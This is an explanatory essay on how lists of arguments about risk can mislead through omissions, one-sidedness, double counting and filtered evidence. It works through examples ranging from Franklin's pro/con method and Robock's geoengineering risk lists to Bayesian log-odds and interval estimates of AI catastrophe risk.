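# Checking lists of arguments about risk for gaps and selection bias

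## Lists of arguments about risk and how they can mislead

People who argue about a risk usually work from a list, such as reasons for and against a plan or ways it could go wrong. The best-known advice on making such a list is in Benjamin Franklin's letter of 19 September 1772 to Joseph Priestley, the English chemist and minister. Lord Shelburne, a politician, had offered Priestley a post as his librarian, and Priestley asked Franklin whether to take it. Franklin replied that he knew too little about the case to advise him, but could explain how he made such decisions himself.

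Benjamin Franklin divided half a sheet of paper into two columns, headed "Pro" and "Con", and over three or four days briefly noted reasons as they came to him. He thought hard cases are hard mainly because the reasons never all come to mind at once. Some turn up one day and others the next, when the first are out of sight, so a person's inclination swings back and forth. Once he had everything on one page, he estimated the weight of each reason. Where a reason for and a reason against seemed equal, he struck out both. If one reason for seemed equal to two against, he struck out all three, and he continued until he could see which side was stronger. He then waited another day or two, and if nothing new and important occurred to him, he decided. He called this "Moral or Prudential Algebra", though he admitted that nobody can weigh reasons as precisely as algebraic quantities.

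The few days Franklin spent collecting reasons for and against a decision deserve as much attention as the columns and the striking out, which most people remember. He could only cancel reasons he had written down, and all of them came from his own head. Waiting a few days works well against forgetting, but it doesn't help with reasons he wouldn't have thought of in a year or would rather not think of.

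A *consideration* is a reason for or against a claim or decision. The *search process* is how a list of considerations was produced, including who looked, where, for how long and with what aim. Franklin's search process was one man thinking for a few days, honestly trying to find out what to do, but many lists about risk are produced differently.

### Three kinds of list

Franklin's sheet lists reasons for and against, but a well-known list from the climate debate, "20 reasons why geoengineering may be a bad idea", gives only reasons against. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, published it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2008). He mainly criticized a proposal to spray sulphate particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth. His reasons include drought, ozone loss and the question of who would control the Earth's temperature.

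Readers easily take reasons that bear on one claim and apply them to a similar one. Whaley and Leinen (2008), in *Geoengineering could buy the time needed to develop a sustainable energy economy*, replied to Robock that his reasons seemed to count against deploying geoengineering, not against studying it. (Both then worked at Climos, a company that hoped to sell carbon offsets from fertilising the ocean.) Robock had already granted much of this, writing that a moderate investment in theoretical research might help to settle the matter.

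Engineers more often list the ways a system can fail. A smoke alarm may fail because its battery is flat, dust has clogged its sensor, or the owner took it down after repeated false alarms. Engineers often arrange such causes in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to whatever could have produced it.

A catalogue of hazards is looser because it lists the harms that an activity or technology could cause without tying them to one verdict or one breakdown. For example, *Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* (Robock, 2014) includes a table of 26 risks, among them drought in Africa and Asia, military use, damage to aircraft and more sunburn. Researchers have compiled similar catalogues for AI.

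The effect of an omission depends on the kind of list. Omitting a reason from a two-column list can shift the balance in either direction, while omitting a failure from the engineer's list makes the alarm look safer than it is. A hazard missing from a catalogue may get no attention, since regulators and funders tend to start from the entries they have. It is harder to say what would make a list complete, and the answer differs between the three kinds.

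### Four faults

Robock kept revising his list for years, so a reader can compare the versions and see what was wrong with the earlier ones. Such a comparison is rarely possible, and it is possible here in large part because he was open about what he was doing.

A list can omit risks even when its author knows the subject well. Robock, an atmospheric scientist, had thought hard about the subject and attended a conference on it, and he described his list in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as "fairly comprehensive". Yet it lacks eight of the 26 risks he listed in 2014: effects on passive solar heating, astronomy, stargazing, satellite observation, aircraft, the electrical properties of the atmosphere, sunburn and the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. A ninth, conflict between countries, had been part of a longer entry about the thermostat. None of the eight looks as grave as a failed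 monsoon. By 2020 the list had grown to 28 risks or concerns, according to Rutgers University's *Publications by Alan Robock on climate intervention (geoengineering)*.

A list can also be one-sided. A search process has *selection bias* if it is more likely to find or keep items on one side, or of one kind, than others of equal merit. Robock's 2008 list is one-sided by design, as its title makes clear. In 2014 he listed five benefits in a separate column: a cooler surface, more plant growth, more carbon taken up by vegetation, beautiful sunsets, and unexpected benefits. Robock knew of the first four in 2008, because they appear in that article. Cooling is in the introduction, the gains in photosynthesis and carbon uptake are under reason 4, on harm to plants, and the sunsets are in brackets after reason 7, on the whitening of the sky. Only the sunsets appear in the twenty headings, so a reader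 who skimmed the headings would have missed the other three benefits.

Later reviewers have taken a different approach. The executive summary of SAPEA's *Solar radiation modification* (2024), an evidence review for the European Commission, has separate parts for rationales, objections, and weighing risks against possible benefits. Separate headings do not guarantee that reviewers searched equally hard for arguments on both sides, but they let readers see when one side has none.

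Lists can also count the same effect more than once. "Degrade terrestrial optical astronomy" and "affect stargazing" are entries 16 and 17 in the 2014 table, and both come largely from the hazier sky already listed as entry 4. The benefits overlap too, since vegetation takes up more carbon because plants grow more. Compilers also combine many effects into one entry. The first benefit, a cooler surface, covers floods, droughts, stronger storms, melting ice and rising seas. Splitting that entry as finely as the risks would greatly change the tally of 26 risks and 5 benefits.

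The remaining problem is how much weight each item deserves. In a message to a geoengineering mailing list, Robock (2020) reminded his colleagues not to judge his table by counting the items on each side. The first benefit listed is that the technology could reduce global warming and many of its effects, and policymakers will have to ask whether that benefit alone outweighs all the risks combined. A colleague had already pointed out in a sidebar to the original article that most science carries some risk of unintended consequences, and that much of it raises questions of commercial and military control. Naming such a risk is therefore an objection only if there is reason to think the risk is unusually large in this case.

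A careful reader can spot and dispute double counting and bad weights because the items are on the page. Missing and one-sided items are harder to detect because the reader lacks the evidence that would reveal them. The discussion below covers these two faults.

### How an item gets onto a list

Before an argument reaches a reader, someone has to think of it, write it down and publish it, others have to pass it on, and someone has to keep it when writing a summary. Bias can enter at any of these stages, even when everyone acts in good faith.

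Suppose the residents of a street are listing arguments about whether to close it to through traffic. They think of quiet evenings and children on bicycles, because they live there. Nobody asks the driver of the bus that would have to go round, who would think of something else. One resident thinks her house would gain value, but she leaves this off the list because it sounds greedy. The list ends up with fifteen items, and the editor of the local newsletter has room for six. He favours the closure, and the six he finds sensible are mostly on his side. Readers then pass on whatever stirred them, chiefly the story of an ambulance that once had to turn round. The secretary of the residents' association then summarises the discussion for the council, giving four reasons in favour a line each and reducing the objections to "some concerns about access".

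Nobody in this story lied, and the biases did not all favour the same side, since the house prices would have been a reason in favour and the ambulance was an objection. But when small biases do favour the same side, they compound quickly. Suppose a reason in favour has a 90% chance of surviving each of the five stages and an equally good objection has an 80% chance. About 59% of the reasons in favour will reach the summary (0.9 multiplied by itself five times), compared with about 33% of the objections. If there were ten of each at the start, the summary would contain roughly six reasons in favour and three objections, even though no single person did anything that looks like slanting.

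Later sources also repeated only some of Robock's reasons. He first wrote them down at a NASA-sponsored conference in November 2006 and published them eighteen months later. Common Dreams (2012), a news site, named two of the twenty, possible military use and the risk of unintended consequences, and linked to the rest. Penn State's *Reasons Against Geoengineering*, a page for a university course, lists "some of the major ones", beginning with regional climate and ocean acidification. A student who reads only that page has to trust someone else's judgement of which reasons are major.

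An author can leave items out even when summarising his own work. Robock's 2014 table omits acid deposition, cirrus clouds and cost, which were all among his reasons in 2008. He had come to think that cost would not be a limiting factor, which explains that omission. The omission of acid deposition is harder to explain, because elsewhere in the same chapter he still writes that the extra sulphur would affect human health and ecosystems. By 2020 he was again naming acid rain to his colleagues as a concern.

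### Odds, likelihood ratios and log-odds

Franklin's weights were rough judgements. When the question is whether a claim is true, probability theory provides a way to put numbers on those weights.

The *odds* on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To take the evidence into account, one multiplies:

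new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Arbital's online explanation *Bayes' rule* gives an example in which one member of a couple, Andrew or Betty, has promised to collect a friend from the airport. The friend has no idea which, so the odds on Betty start at 1 to 1. The couple own a blue car and a red one, and Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to take the blue one. Betty is four times as likely as Andrew to honk and twice as likely to be there already when the friend comes out. The friend comes out to find the blue car waiting, and the driver honks. The likelihood ratios for Betty are 1/2, 4 and 2, which multiply to 4, so the odds on Betty are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

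Multiplication is awkward to do by eye, and logarithms turn it into addition. The *log-odds* of a claim are the natural logarithm of its odds. Even odds come out as zero, a positive number favours the claim and a negative number counts against it. (Arbital uses logarithms to base 2, which changes the size of the units and nothing else.) In the example the sum is

0 − 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 = 1.39

and 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4. The blue car and the early arrival cancel exactly. Franklin would have struck out both and let the honk decide.

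This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once the friend knows who is driving, one observation gives no further clue to another. If Betty honks mostly when she has been waiting for a while, the honk and the early arrival overlap as evidence, and adding both in full counts the overlap twice. Two people can also agree about every item on a list and still disagree about the claim because they started with different odds. Finally, log-odds deal only with evidence about what is true, but Priestley was deciding what to do, so his columns would also have held things he wanted.

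With numbers in place, it is easy to see what each of the four faults does to the friend's answer.

| What the friend does | Odds on Betty | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three observations correctly | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Forgets that the car was already there | 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Leaves out the one item that favours Andrew | 8 to 1 | 2.08 | 89% |
| Counts the honk twice | 16 to 1 | 2.77 | 94% |
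| Rates the honk at 10 instead of 4 | 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 91% |

The list doesn't show whether the friend's search missed an observation at random or selectively, since either way it has two observations where there should be three. A friend who forgets things at random will lean too far towards Betty on some trips and too far towards Andrew on others, while one who tends to leave out whatever favours Andrew will lean towards Betty nearly every time, and usually further the more there is to observe.

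## What it means for a list to be complete

The friend at the airport knows there were three things to observe, so she can notice when one is missing. People who list arguments about a risk rarely know how many there should be, and they don't all mean the same thing by "complete".

A list is complete *by count* if it contains every relevant consideration. It is complete *by weight* if it contains practically all the weight of the relevant considerations, measured by adding up their sizes regardless of which side each one favours. It is complete *for the decision* if nothing omitted would change what the reader should do. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant considerations that a list contains, by count or by weight.

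A list can include almost every relevant consideration and still support the wrong conclusion. Suppose a town council wants to know whether an old bridge will last another ten years, and twenty independent considerations bear on the question. Nineteen of them, such as light traffic and good drainage, each raise the log-odds that it will last by 0.1. The twentieth, a crack in a hidden beam, lowers the log-odds by 3. The council has listed the first nineteen, or 95% of the considerations, but missed the crack. Starting from even odds, its list gives log-odds of +1.9, or an 87% probability that the bridge will last. Including the crack would reduce the log-odds to −1.1 and the probability to 25%.

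Other lists fail or succeed in other combinations:

| On the list | Missing | Coverage by count | Coverage by weight | Sign of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteen items at +0.1 | One at −3 | 95% | 39% | Wrong |
| One item at −3 | Nineteen at +0.1 | 5% | 61% | Right |
| Two items, at +2.0 and −1.9 | One at −0.2 | 67% | 95% | Wrong |

If an inspector had found only the crack, that one-item list would have been better than the council's. When a question is finely balanced, even a list that captures 95% of the weight of the arguments is not enough, because the missing 5% could change the answer.

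Whether a wrong total matters depends on the decision the council will use it for. If the council would keep the bridge open only at a probability above 99%, it would close the bridge at either 87% or 25%, so leaving out the crack doesn't affect the decision. Omitted items also have to be judged together. If a list totals +1 and lacks twelve items worth −0.1 each, adding all twelve would make the total negative, even though adding any one of them would not.

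Count is the easiest standard to quote and the least useful, because compilers can change it by splitting or merging entries, as Robock's tables show. Completeness for the decision is sometimes the easiest standard to establish, though it sounds the most demanding. The council doesn't need to know what is missing if it has good reason to think the missing entries couldn't add up to more than the total it already has.

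### Considerations that reverse the verdict

In his Oxford talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) used the term *crucial consideration* for one that would overturn the conclusions people would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts. He compared it to a hiker's discovery that the magnet in her compass has come loose. She has been fine-tuning her route and working out how much water she can pour away, and now she can't trust any of her readings. This is worse than the crack in the beam, which outweighs the nineteen good signs but leaves each of them worth what it was. The loose magnet makes the earlier readings worthless, so no sum of independent weights can represent its effect.

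Bostrom worried that such discoveries may keep coming. One of his examples is whether to give more money to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It promises better medicine and cleaner energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, which is perhaps a reason not to. If it is possible, though, somebody will develop it anyway, and it had better be responsible people. But those people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers. On the other hand, nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early will take longer, so starting now would give more time. A reason for delay is that machine intelligence or universal surveillance might arrive first and remove much of the danger. Finally, people who oppose the funding will make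 enemies of the scientists they hope to influence, so they should cooperate instead.

Bostrom called such a sequence a deliberation ladder, and saw no clear reason to think he had reached the top of this one. How serious this is depends on the size of the steps. If a running total goes from +1 to −0.5 to +0.25, the verdict reverses every time, but the total is approaching zero and a mistake matters less and less. If it goes from +1 to −1 and back to +1, the latest total is a poor guide to the next. Bostrom did not measure his steps, and it is hard to see how he could have.

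He expected ladders mostly where people pursue very large and distant goals. Billions of people have tried to live an ordinary good life and have had plenty of feedback, but nobody has steered a civilisation over millions of years. He tentatively advised avoiding irrevocable steps, paying for more analysis, and changing one's estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, since another such argument may follow.

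### Closed lists, open lists and "something else"

Some lists can be complete as a matter of logic. A *closed* list, which mathematicians call a partition, divides all possible cases among its entries, so exactly one entry must hold. "Andrew or Betty" is closed, given that one of them has come to the airport. An *open* list has no guarantee of completeness. Franklin's columns, Robock's reasons and nearly all catalogues of hazards are open.

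Engineers can often make the top level of a fault tree complete. If a household sleeps through a fire, then either no smoke reached the alarm, or the alarm failed to detect the smoke that reached it, or it detected the smoke but made no sound, or it sounded and nobody woke. These four cases cover every possibility. But the list of causes under each case, such as a flat battery or a dusty sensor, may still be missing some.

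A question can also have possible answers outside the range it suggests. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example in a debate published in 1962 and reprinted in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015). "What is the melting point of californium?" seems to allow only temperatures as answers, but the metal might turn straight to vapour or soften gradually as glass does, in which case it would have no melting point.

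Anyone can close an open list by adding "something else" at the bottom. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, credits the philosopher Abner Shimony with the name for this entry, the *catch-all* hypothesis. Salmon's example is the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of particles or of waves. Physicists could not be sure that either theory was true, so a correct calculation needs a third entry, C, for "neither". If T₁ and T₂ are the two theories and E is the evidence, then

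P(T₁ given E) = P(T₁) × P(E given T₁) ÷ [P(T₁) × P(E given T₁) + P(T₂) × P(E given T₂) + P(C) × P(E given C)]

The last term, the probability of the evidence given "something else", is the problem. Unlike a specific theory of light, "neither of these" implies almost nothing about what an experiment will show. The probability of the evidence given "neither of these" is an average over every theory that nobody has proposed, weighted by how likely each theory is. Some of those theories would make the evidence certain and others would rule it out. Salmon argued that working out the average would require guessing the future history of science. The British statistician George Barnard had told Savage more simply that nobody knows the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else".

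Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give an example in which leaving out a possibility matters a great deal. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. That result has a probability of one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one. If she thought the two equally likely at the start, carelessness is now more than three million times as likely as care. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. If she had given that possibility a 1% chance at the start, the five results would have raised it to 98%.

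Salmon avoided this problem by comparing only the listed theories with each other. The catch-all term cancels in the ratio of two listed theories' probabilities, so nobody has to estimate it. But the ratio shows only how probable one theory is relative to the other. It would therefore be a mistake to close the restaurant because of the inspector's ratio of three million to one, even though that ratio is correct.

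### Two arguments that the list is probably too short

The inspector was lucky to think of the strips in time. Two philosophers have argued that people choosing among explanations often have no good reason to expect that they have thought of the right one.

In a 2006 book, Kyle Stanford made an argument from the history of science, and *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) sets out his reasoning and the main replies. Stanford began from the premise that scientists often reach their fundamental theories by refuting every rival but one, and that this works only if they have considered all the serious rivals. One objection is that much scientific knowledge doesn't rest on this kind of elimination. Stanford could accept that, because his target is theories about remote parts of nature, where nobody can be confident of having considered every serious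 rival.

The next premise is that capable scientists have repeatedly failed to think of rival theories that the evidence of their own day supported equally well. Stanford's main cases come from the study of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that the features of parents directly produced those of their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might produce both. Francis Galton overlooked the possibility that the effect of one hereditary unit depends on the others. August Weismann did not conceive of specialised cells that each keep a full copy of the hereditary information. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that these are failures of individuals in a small profession, which corrected them fairly quickly. Stanford replied that the space of serious possibilities seems to have no clear limit, so more scientists and more time may never exhaust it. Ruhmkorff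 finds this too quick, because people may be bad at thinking of rival theories without there always being one they have missed.

Stanford's last premise is that today's scientists are in the same position as Darwin, Galton and Weismann. Ruhmkorff objects that the sample is biased. It contains only theories that scientists have since abandoned, and the replacement was nearly always a theory that nobody had thought of when scientists first accepted the old one. A historian who studies such cases will therefore almost always find an unconceived rival, whether or not current theories have any. Stanford might answer that he drew his cases from history at large, which also contains theories that have survived. Ruhmkorff says the argument would then depend on how often past theories turned out false, which would bring it close to the pessimistic induction, an older argument that present theories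 will fail because past ones did. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, distinguish the two, arguing that Stanford's induction is about theorists and the older one is about theories.

Stanford concluded that people should not literally believe even the best theories about remote parts of nature. Chakravartty (2016) holds that a more selective realism, which believes only certain parts of a theory, can arguably survive the argument. Stanford generally replies to such proposals that nobody has found a way to tell in advance which parts will last. Magnus (2009) defends the argument but draws a narrower conclusion, about only some theories. The narrower conclusion seems right for lists of risks. The history gives good reason to think that a compiler will miss some risks, but much weaker reason to think that an important one always remains.

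Bas van Fraassen's 1989 argument, which doesn't rely on historical evidence, concerns *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis would best explain the evidence. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts one of van Fraassen's examples. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and her cheese disappears. She thinks of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. Because she hasn't thought of a mouse, the prank is only the best of a bad lot, and it would be absurd to believe it.

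The argument has three premises, and each has met a serious objection.

1. *People can compare only the explanations that someone has thought of.* Peter Lipton, the best-known defender of this kind of inference, replied that one can always compare a hypothesis with its own negation, and those two form a closed list. Dellsén answers that a negation usually explains nothing. If you come home to a broken lock and missing valuables, "there was no break-in" accounts for neither, so any hypothesis that explained them would beat its negation automatically.
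2. *Being good at ranking explanations gives no assurance that the true one is among them.* Lipton thought that it does. To rank well, scientists need background theories that are roughly true, and they found those theories by proposing and ranking earlier ones, so they must be good at proposing too. Dellsén replies that "ranking well" has two meanings here. Scientists may rank theories correctly by the evidence they have, but they can do that with badly mistaken background theories. If ranking well means putting the theory closest to the truth on top, nobody has shown that they can do it. For decades geologists had good evidence for fixed continents, and the continents were moving.
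3. *A sound rule of inference should make its conclusion probable whenever its premises are true.* Jonah Schupbach objected that no rule can guarantee good material, and that even a valid deduction goes wrong if it starts from falsehoods. But the woman with the missing cheese started from no falsehoods, Dellsén points out. She did hear the scratching, and the prank was the best explanation on her list.

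So a person who believes the top item also needs the premise that the truth is probably on the list. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen himself, insist on such a premise in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997). Stanford claims that the truth is usually missing in the case of fundamental theories. Van Fraassen doesn't make that claim, but leaves it to whoever made the list to give a reason for thinking the truth is on it.

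Sometimes there is reason to think a list is complete. People have dealt with mice for thousands of years, so a householder who has considered vermin, pets and burglars has probably covered the ways that cheese disappears. The mere suspicion that something may be missing applies equally to every list, so it is no reason to trust one less than another. Shimony similarly argues in *Vindication* that inquiry would stop if the mere possibility of some unspecified bias undermined every experiment.

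### Complete within a stated scope

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would repair inference to the best explanation by restricting its use to people who already have justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations. An investigator could meet this requirement late in an inquiry, whereas nobody can meet the demand it replaces, which is to have considered every explanation.

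Other claims of completeness need a limit of the same kind. An engineer can go through an alarm's parts and list every way the failure of one component could silence it, but could never finish listing everything that could go wrong with it. With 40 components there are 40 single failures, 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, so the engineer might reasonably claim to have covered the singles and the pairs. That claim doesn't cover other causes, such as the owner taking the alarm down, and readers can see that only if the engineer has stated the scope. For a list of arguments, a useful statement of scope would include the exact claim, the kinds of consideration sought, the smallest weight worth recording, and where people searched and when they stopped.

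Dennis Lindley, another British statistician in the 1962 debate, thought it was enough to treat a probability over listed hypotheses as conditional on there being no others, and to add a new hypothesis if someone thought of one. Barnard replied that such probabilities can't be compared with one another. Suppose one experimenter finds a probability of one third that a penny is unbiased, and another finds the same for a different penny after considering different alternatives. The two probabilities rest on different conditions, so Barnard saw no reason to act alike on them. Lindley said he would bet at 2 to 1 on either. Barnard answered that he could do so only if he knew the condition was true, and a third statistician, I. J. Good, suggested making the bet conditional.

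Bookmakers can cancel a conditional bet if the condition fails, but a council that has kept its bridge open can't undo that decision when somebody finds the crack. This favours Barnard's position wherever people must act on the list. Egon Pearson, who was also present, suggested drily that one should start out knowing that the probabilities are conditional and forget it on reaching the answer. Summaries of risk assessments make this easy to do, because the scope is usually in the introduction and people quote the number.

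### Two ways to represent what is missing

Reserving some probability for the catch-all can help keep the condition in view. The inspector might give 10% to "something else" and split the remaining 90% equally between a careful kitchen and a careless one. When she later thinks of contaminated strips, she takes their probability out of the 10%, and the ratio between the other two stays the same. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off".

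The method requires choosing how much probability to reserve for the catch-all, "something else", and the experts don't agree even roughly on the amount. Savage thought it was usually very small. Shimony, as Salmon reports him, would allow a fairly high probability, because science is difficult and the right theory has so often been one that nobody had yet conceived. Experiments discussed below show that people tend to give the catch-all too little. Earman also worried that each new theory would have to take its probability from what earlier ones had left, so later theories would start with smaller and smaller shares.

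Even if she settles on 10%, she still needs the probability of five positive tests given "something else", which is harder to estimate. If she guesses one in 100,000, the probability that the kitchen is careless is 99%, but if she guesses one in a hundred, it is 13%. Nothing she knows supports one guess over the other. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave both quantities as unspecified symbols, or leave out the catch-all and state that the results hold only within the list. This is honest, but it only allows comparisons between the listed hypotheses and doesn't give their overall probability.

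The other way is to replace the single probability with an interval. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes this for the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. The interval runs from *belief* to *plausibility*, two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn's example is a die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that it will land on a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. Someone giving a single probability might say 1/3, based on the sides you have seen, but that number wouldn't show that half the die is unknown.

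Lohn writes such judgements as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He gets the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. In a study he discusses, a group worried about AI put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a sceptical group put it at 0.001. The worried group's figure could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], which means no ignorance, or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which means almost total ignorance. The two groups could even have the same certainty that catastrophe will happen, 0.0005, and differ only in their certainty that it won't and in their ignorance. Lohn doesn't claim that they meant this, and evidence from a related study suggests that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe. He recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is on each side.

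Intervals have drawbacks too. Suppose that two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each figure is ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. If the rest is confidence that nothing will happen, the result depends on how their disagreement is treated. Dempster's rule spreads the conflicting part proportionally over the other numbers and gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. He also concedes that the inputs are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. A large figure for ignorance means only that much is unknown. Finding out what to look for, or how many considerations are missing,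 requires the separate methods described below.

An interval can still be enough to make a decision. If someone offers you ten to one on a star, you should take the bet no matter what is on the three unseen sides, because even a chance of 1/6 makes it a good one. At even money, you would want to see another side first, because the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

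## What a selected list of arguments is evidence for

Suppose the person offering you a bet on the die also chose which three sides to show you. The limits of 1/6 and 4/6 still hold, because you saw one star and two blanks. But 1/3 is no longer a sensible guess. Somebody who wants you to bet on a star would have shown you a second star if the die had one, so the hidden sides are probably all blank, which would make your chance of rolling a star 1/6.

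*Filtered evidence* is evidence that reaches you only because someone chose to pass it on. The rule for handling it is to update on both the item and the fact that this source reported it, which means using the likelihood ratio of the report rather than that of the item alone.

The essayist and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with a coin. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky's answer is that your probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Three possible ways of choosing give very different results:

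| How the speaker chooses | Likelihood ratio for a heads-biased coin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Decides before flipping to report flips 4, 6 and 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Names every head and no tails | 1/16 | 6% |

In the last row the speaker's silence about the other seven flips means that they were all tails.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern show that a listener can safely ignore how a speaker chose what to report only if the speaker was equally likely to make the report in every situation in which it would be true, and that this condition holds rather rarely. In one of their examples, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If a knows that the jailer avoids naming c whenever he can, then on hearing "c" a can conclude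 that he will die himself, because the jailer could have named b if a were going to live.

### Twelve arguments and eight

The same reasoning applies to a list of arguments. Suppose there are 20 equally strong arguments about a claim. If the claim is true, 12 are for it and 8 are against it, and if it is false, the numbers are reversed. The people searching for arguments find 75% of those for the claim and 25% of those against it.

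| | Arguments that exist | Arguments on the list, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 12 for, 8 against | 9 for, 2 against |
| Claim false | 8 for, 12 against | 6 for, 3 against |

A reader who only counts the arguments will see support for the claim in both cases. If the searchers find each argument independently, the list for a false claim will have more arguments for it than against it about 90% of the time. A reader who knows the search rates can correct for them by dividing the number of arguments found on each side by that side's rate. Six arguments for the claim divided by 0.75 is 8, and three against it divided by 0.25 is 12, so the claim is probably false.

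How much does a list of six for and three against tell the reader? If the searchers had looked equally hard on both sides, that list would be 8.4 times as probable for a true claim as for a false one. Starting from even odds, the reader would reach 89%. With the lopsided search, the same list is 9.6 times as probable for a *false* claim, and the reader should end up at 9%. The entries are identical, but a true claim would have required the searchers to miss six of the twelve arguments that they are good at finding. Even a list with seven arguments for and two against is nearly twice as probable if the claim is false. (A list with nine for can only come from a true claim, since a false one has just eight, but that certainty is an artefact of fixing the totals exactly.)

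### Unknown search rates and shared premises

Readers seldom know the search rates. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, saying that what people really want to know is which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply. Without that knowledge, the same list fits opposite conclusions. Each of these searches would produce six arguments for and three against on average:

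| Share found, for | Share found, against | Arguments that exist |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 8 for, 12 against |
| 60% | 30% | 10 for, 10 against |
| 50% | 37.5% | 12 for, 8 against |

A reader may still be able to set a limit on the bias. A list of six arguments for the claim and three against favours the claim unless the searchers were more than twice as likely to find an argument for it as one against it. For a list of nine for and two against, they would have to be more than four and a half times as likely. A reader who is confident that the bias is no worse than threefold can therefore draw a conclusion from the second list but not from the first.

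Another approach is to average over the possibilities. Suppose the reader thinks the six-to-three list is equally likely to have come from the 75%-and-25% search or from a fair search that finds half of everything. The probability of the claim is then 40%, close to where it started, because uncertainty about the search removes most of the list's value as evidence.

A third approach is to prepare for the worst case. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game against a speaker who wants to leave the listener as badly informed as possible. For example, someone rolls a fair die and can tell you only "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". You hear "1 to 4". If the speaker tosses a coin whenever both messages would be true, the probability of a 3 is 1/6, not the 1/4 you would get by treating the four numbers as equally likely. If you know nothing about how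 the speaker chooses, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1/3. The paper's worst-case answer, under a common way of scoring predictions, is also 1/6, and it limits your expected loss whatever the speaker does. But this method requires knowing every message the speaker could have sent, and nobody has that full set for an open list of arguments.

Readers can also overestimate the strength of a list by counting arguments that share a premise as if they were independent. Suppose nine arguments for keeping a bridge open rest on only three premises, such as last year's traffic count, and arguments from the same premise add nothing to each other. If each independent argument doubles the odds that the bridge should stay open, a reader who counts all nine multiplies the odds by 512, when the three premises justify multiplying them by only 8. People make this mistake even in simple settings.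 In an experiment that Mayskaya (2017) ran with Li Song, participants in a circle of four passed information to one another and seemed not to allow for hearing the same information more than once. This may be partly rational, since participants also had to allow for other people's mistakes.

Shared premises also make dividing by the search rates less reliable, because someone who finds a premise tends to find all the arguments that rest on it. Suppose the twelve arguments for a true claim rest on four premises, three on each, and searchers find each premise with a probability of 75%. They still list nine arguments on average, but they list only six about 21% of the time, compared with 4% if they found each argument separately. Listing six arguments in favour is then much weaker evidence that the claim is false.

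### Whether a one-sided list is evidence at all

In *The Bottom Line*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays him more. The owner of box B wins, so the arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. Above it he lists only the signs that favour B, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A curious inquirer instead writes down all the signs for both boxes and then works out a probability. Her conclusion depends on the signs, but the arguer's was fixed before he looked at them, so Yudkowsky says his conclusion is evidence only of which owner bid more.

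This is true of the conclusion but not of the whole sheet. dkl9 (2023) objects in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so a convincing case for a claim is some evidence that it is true. A reader can compare the case with the one they would expect from a hired arguer.

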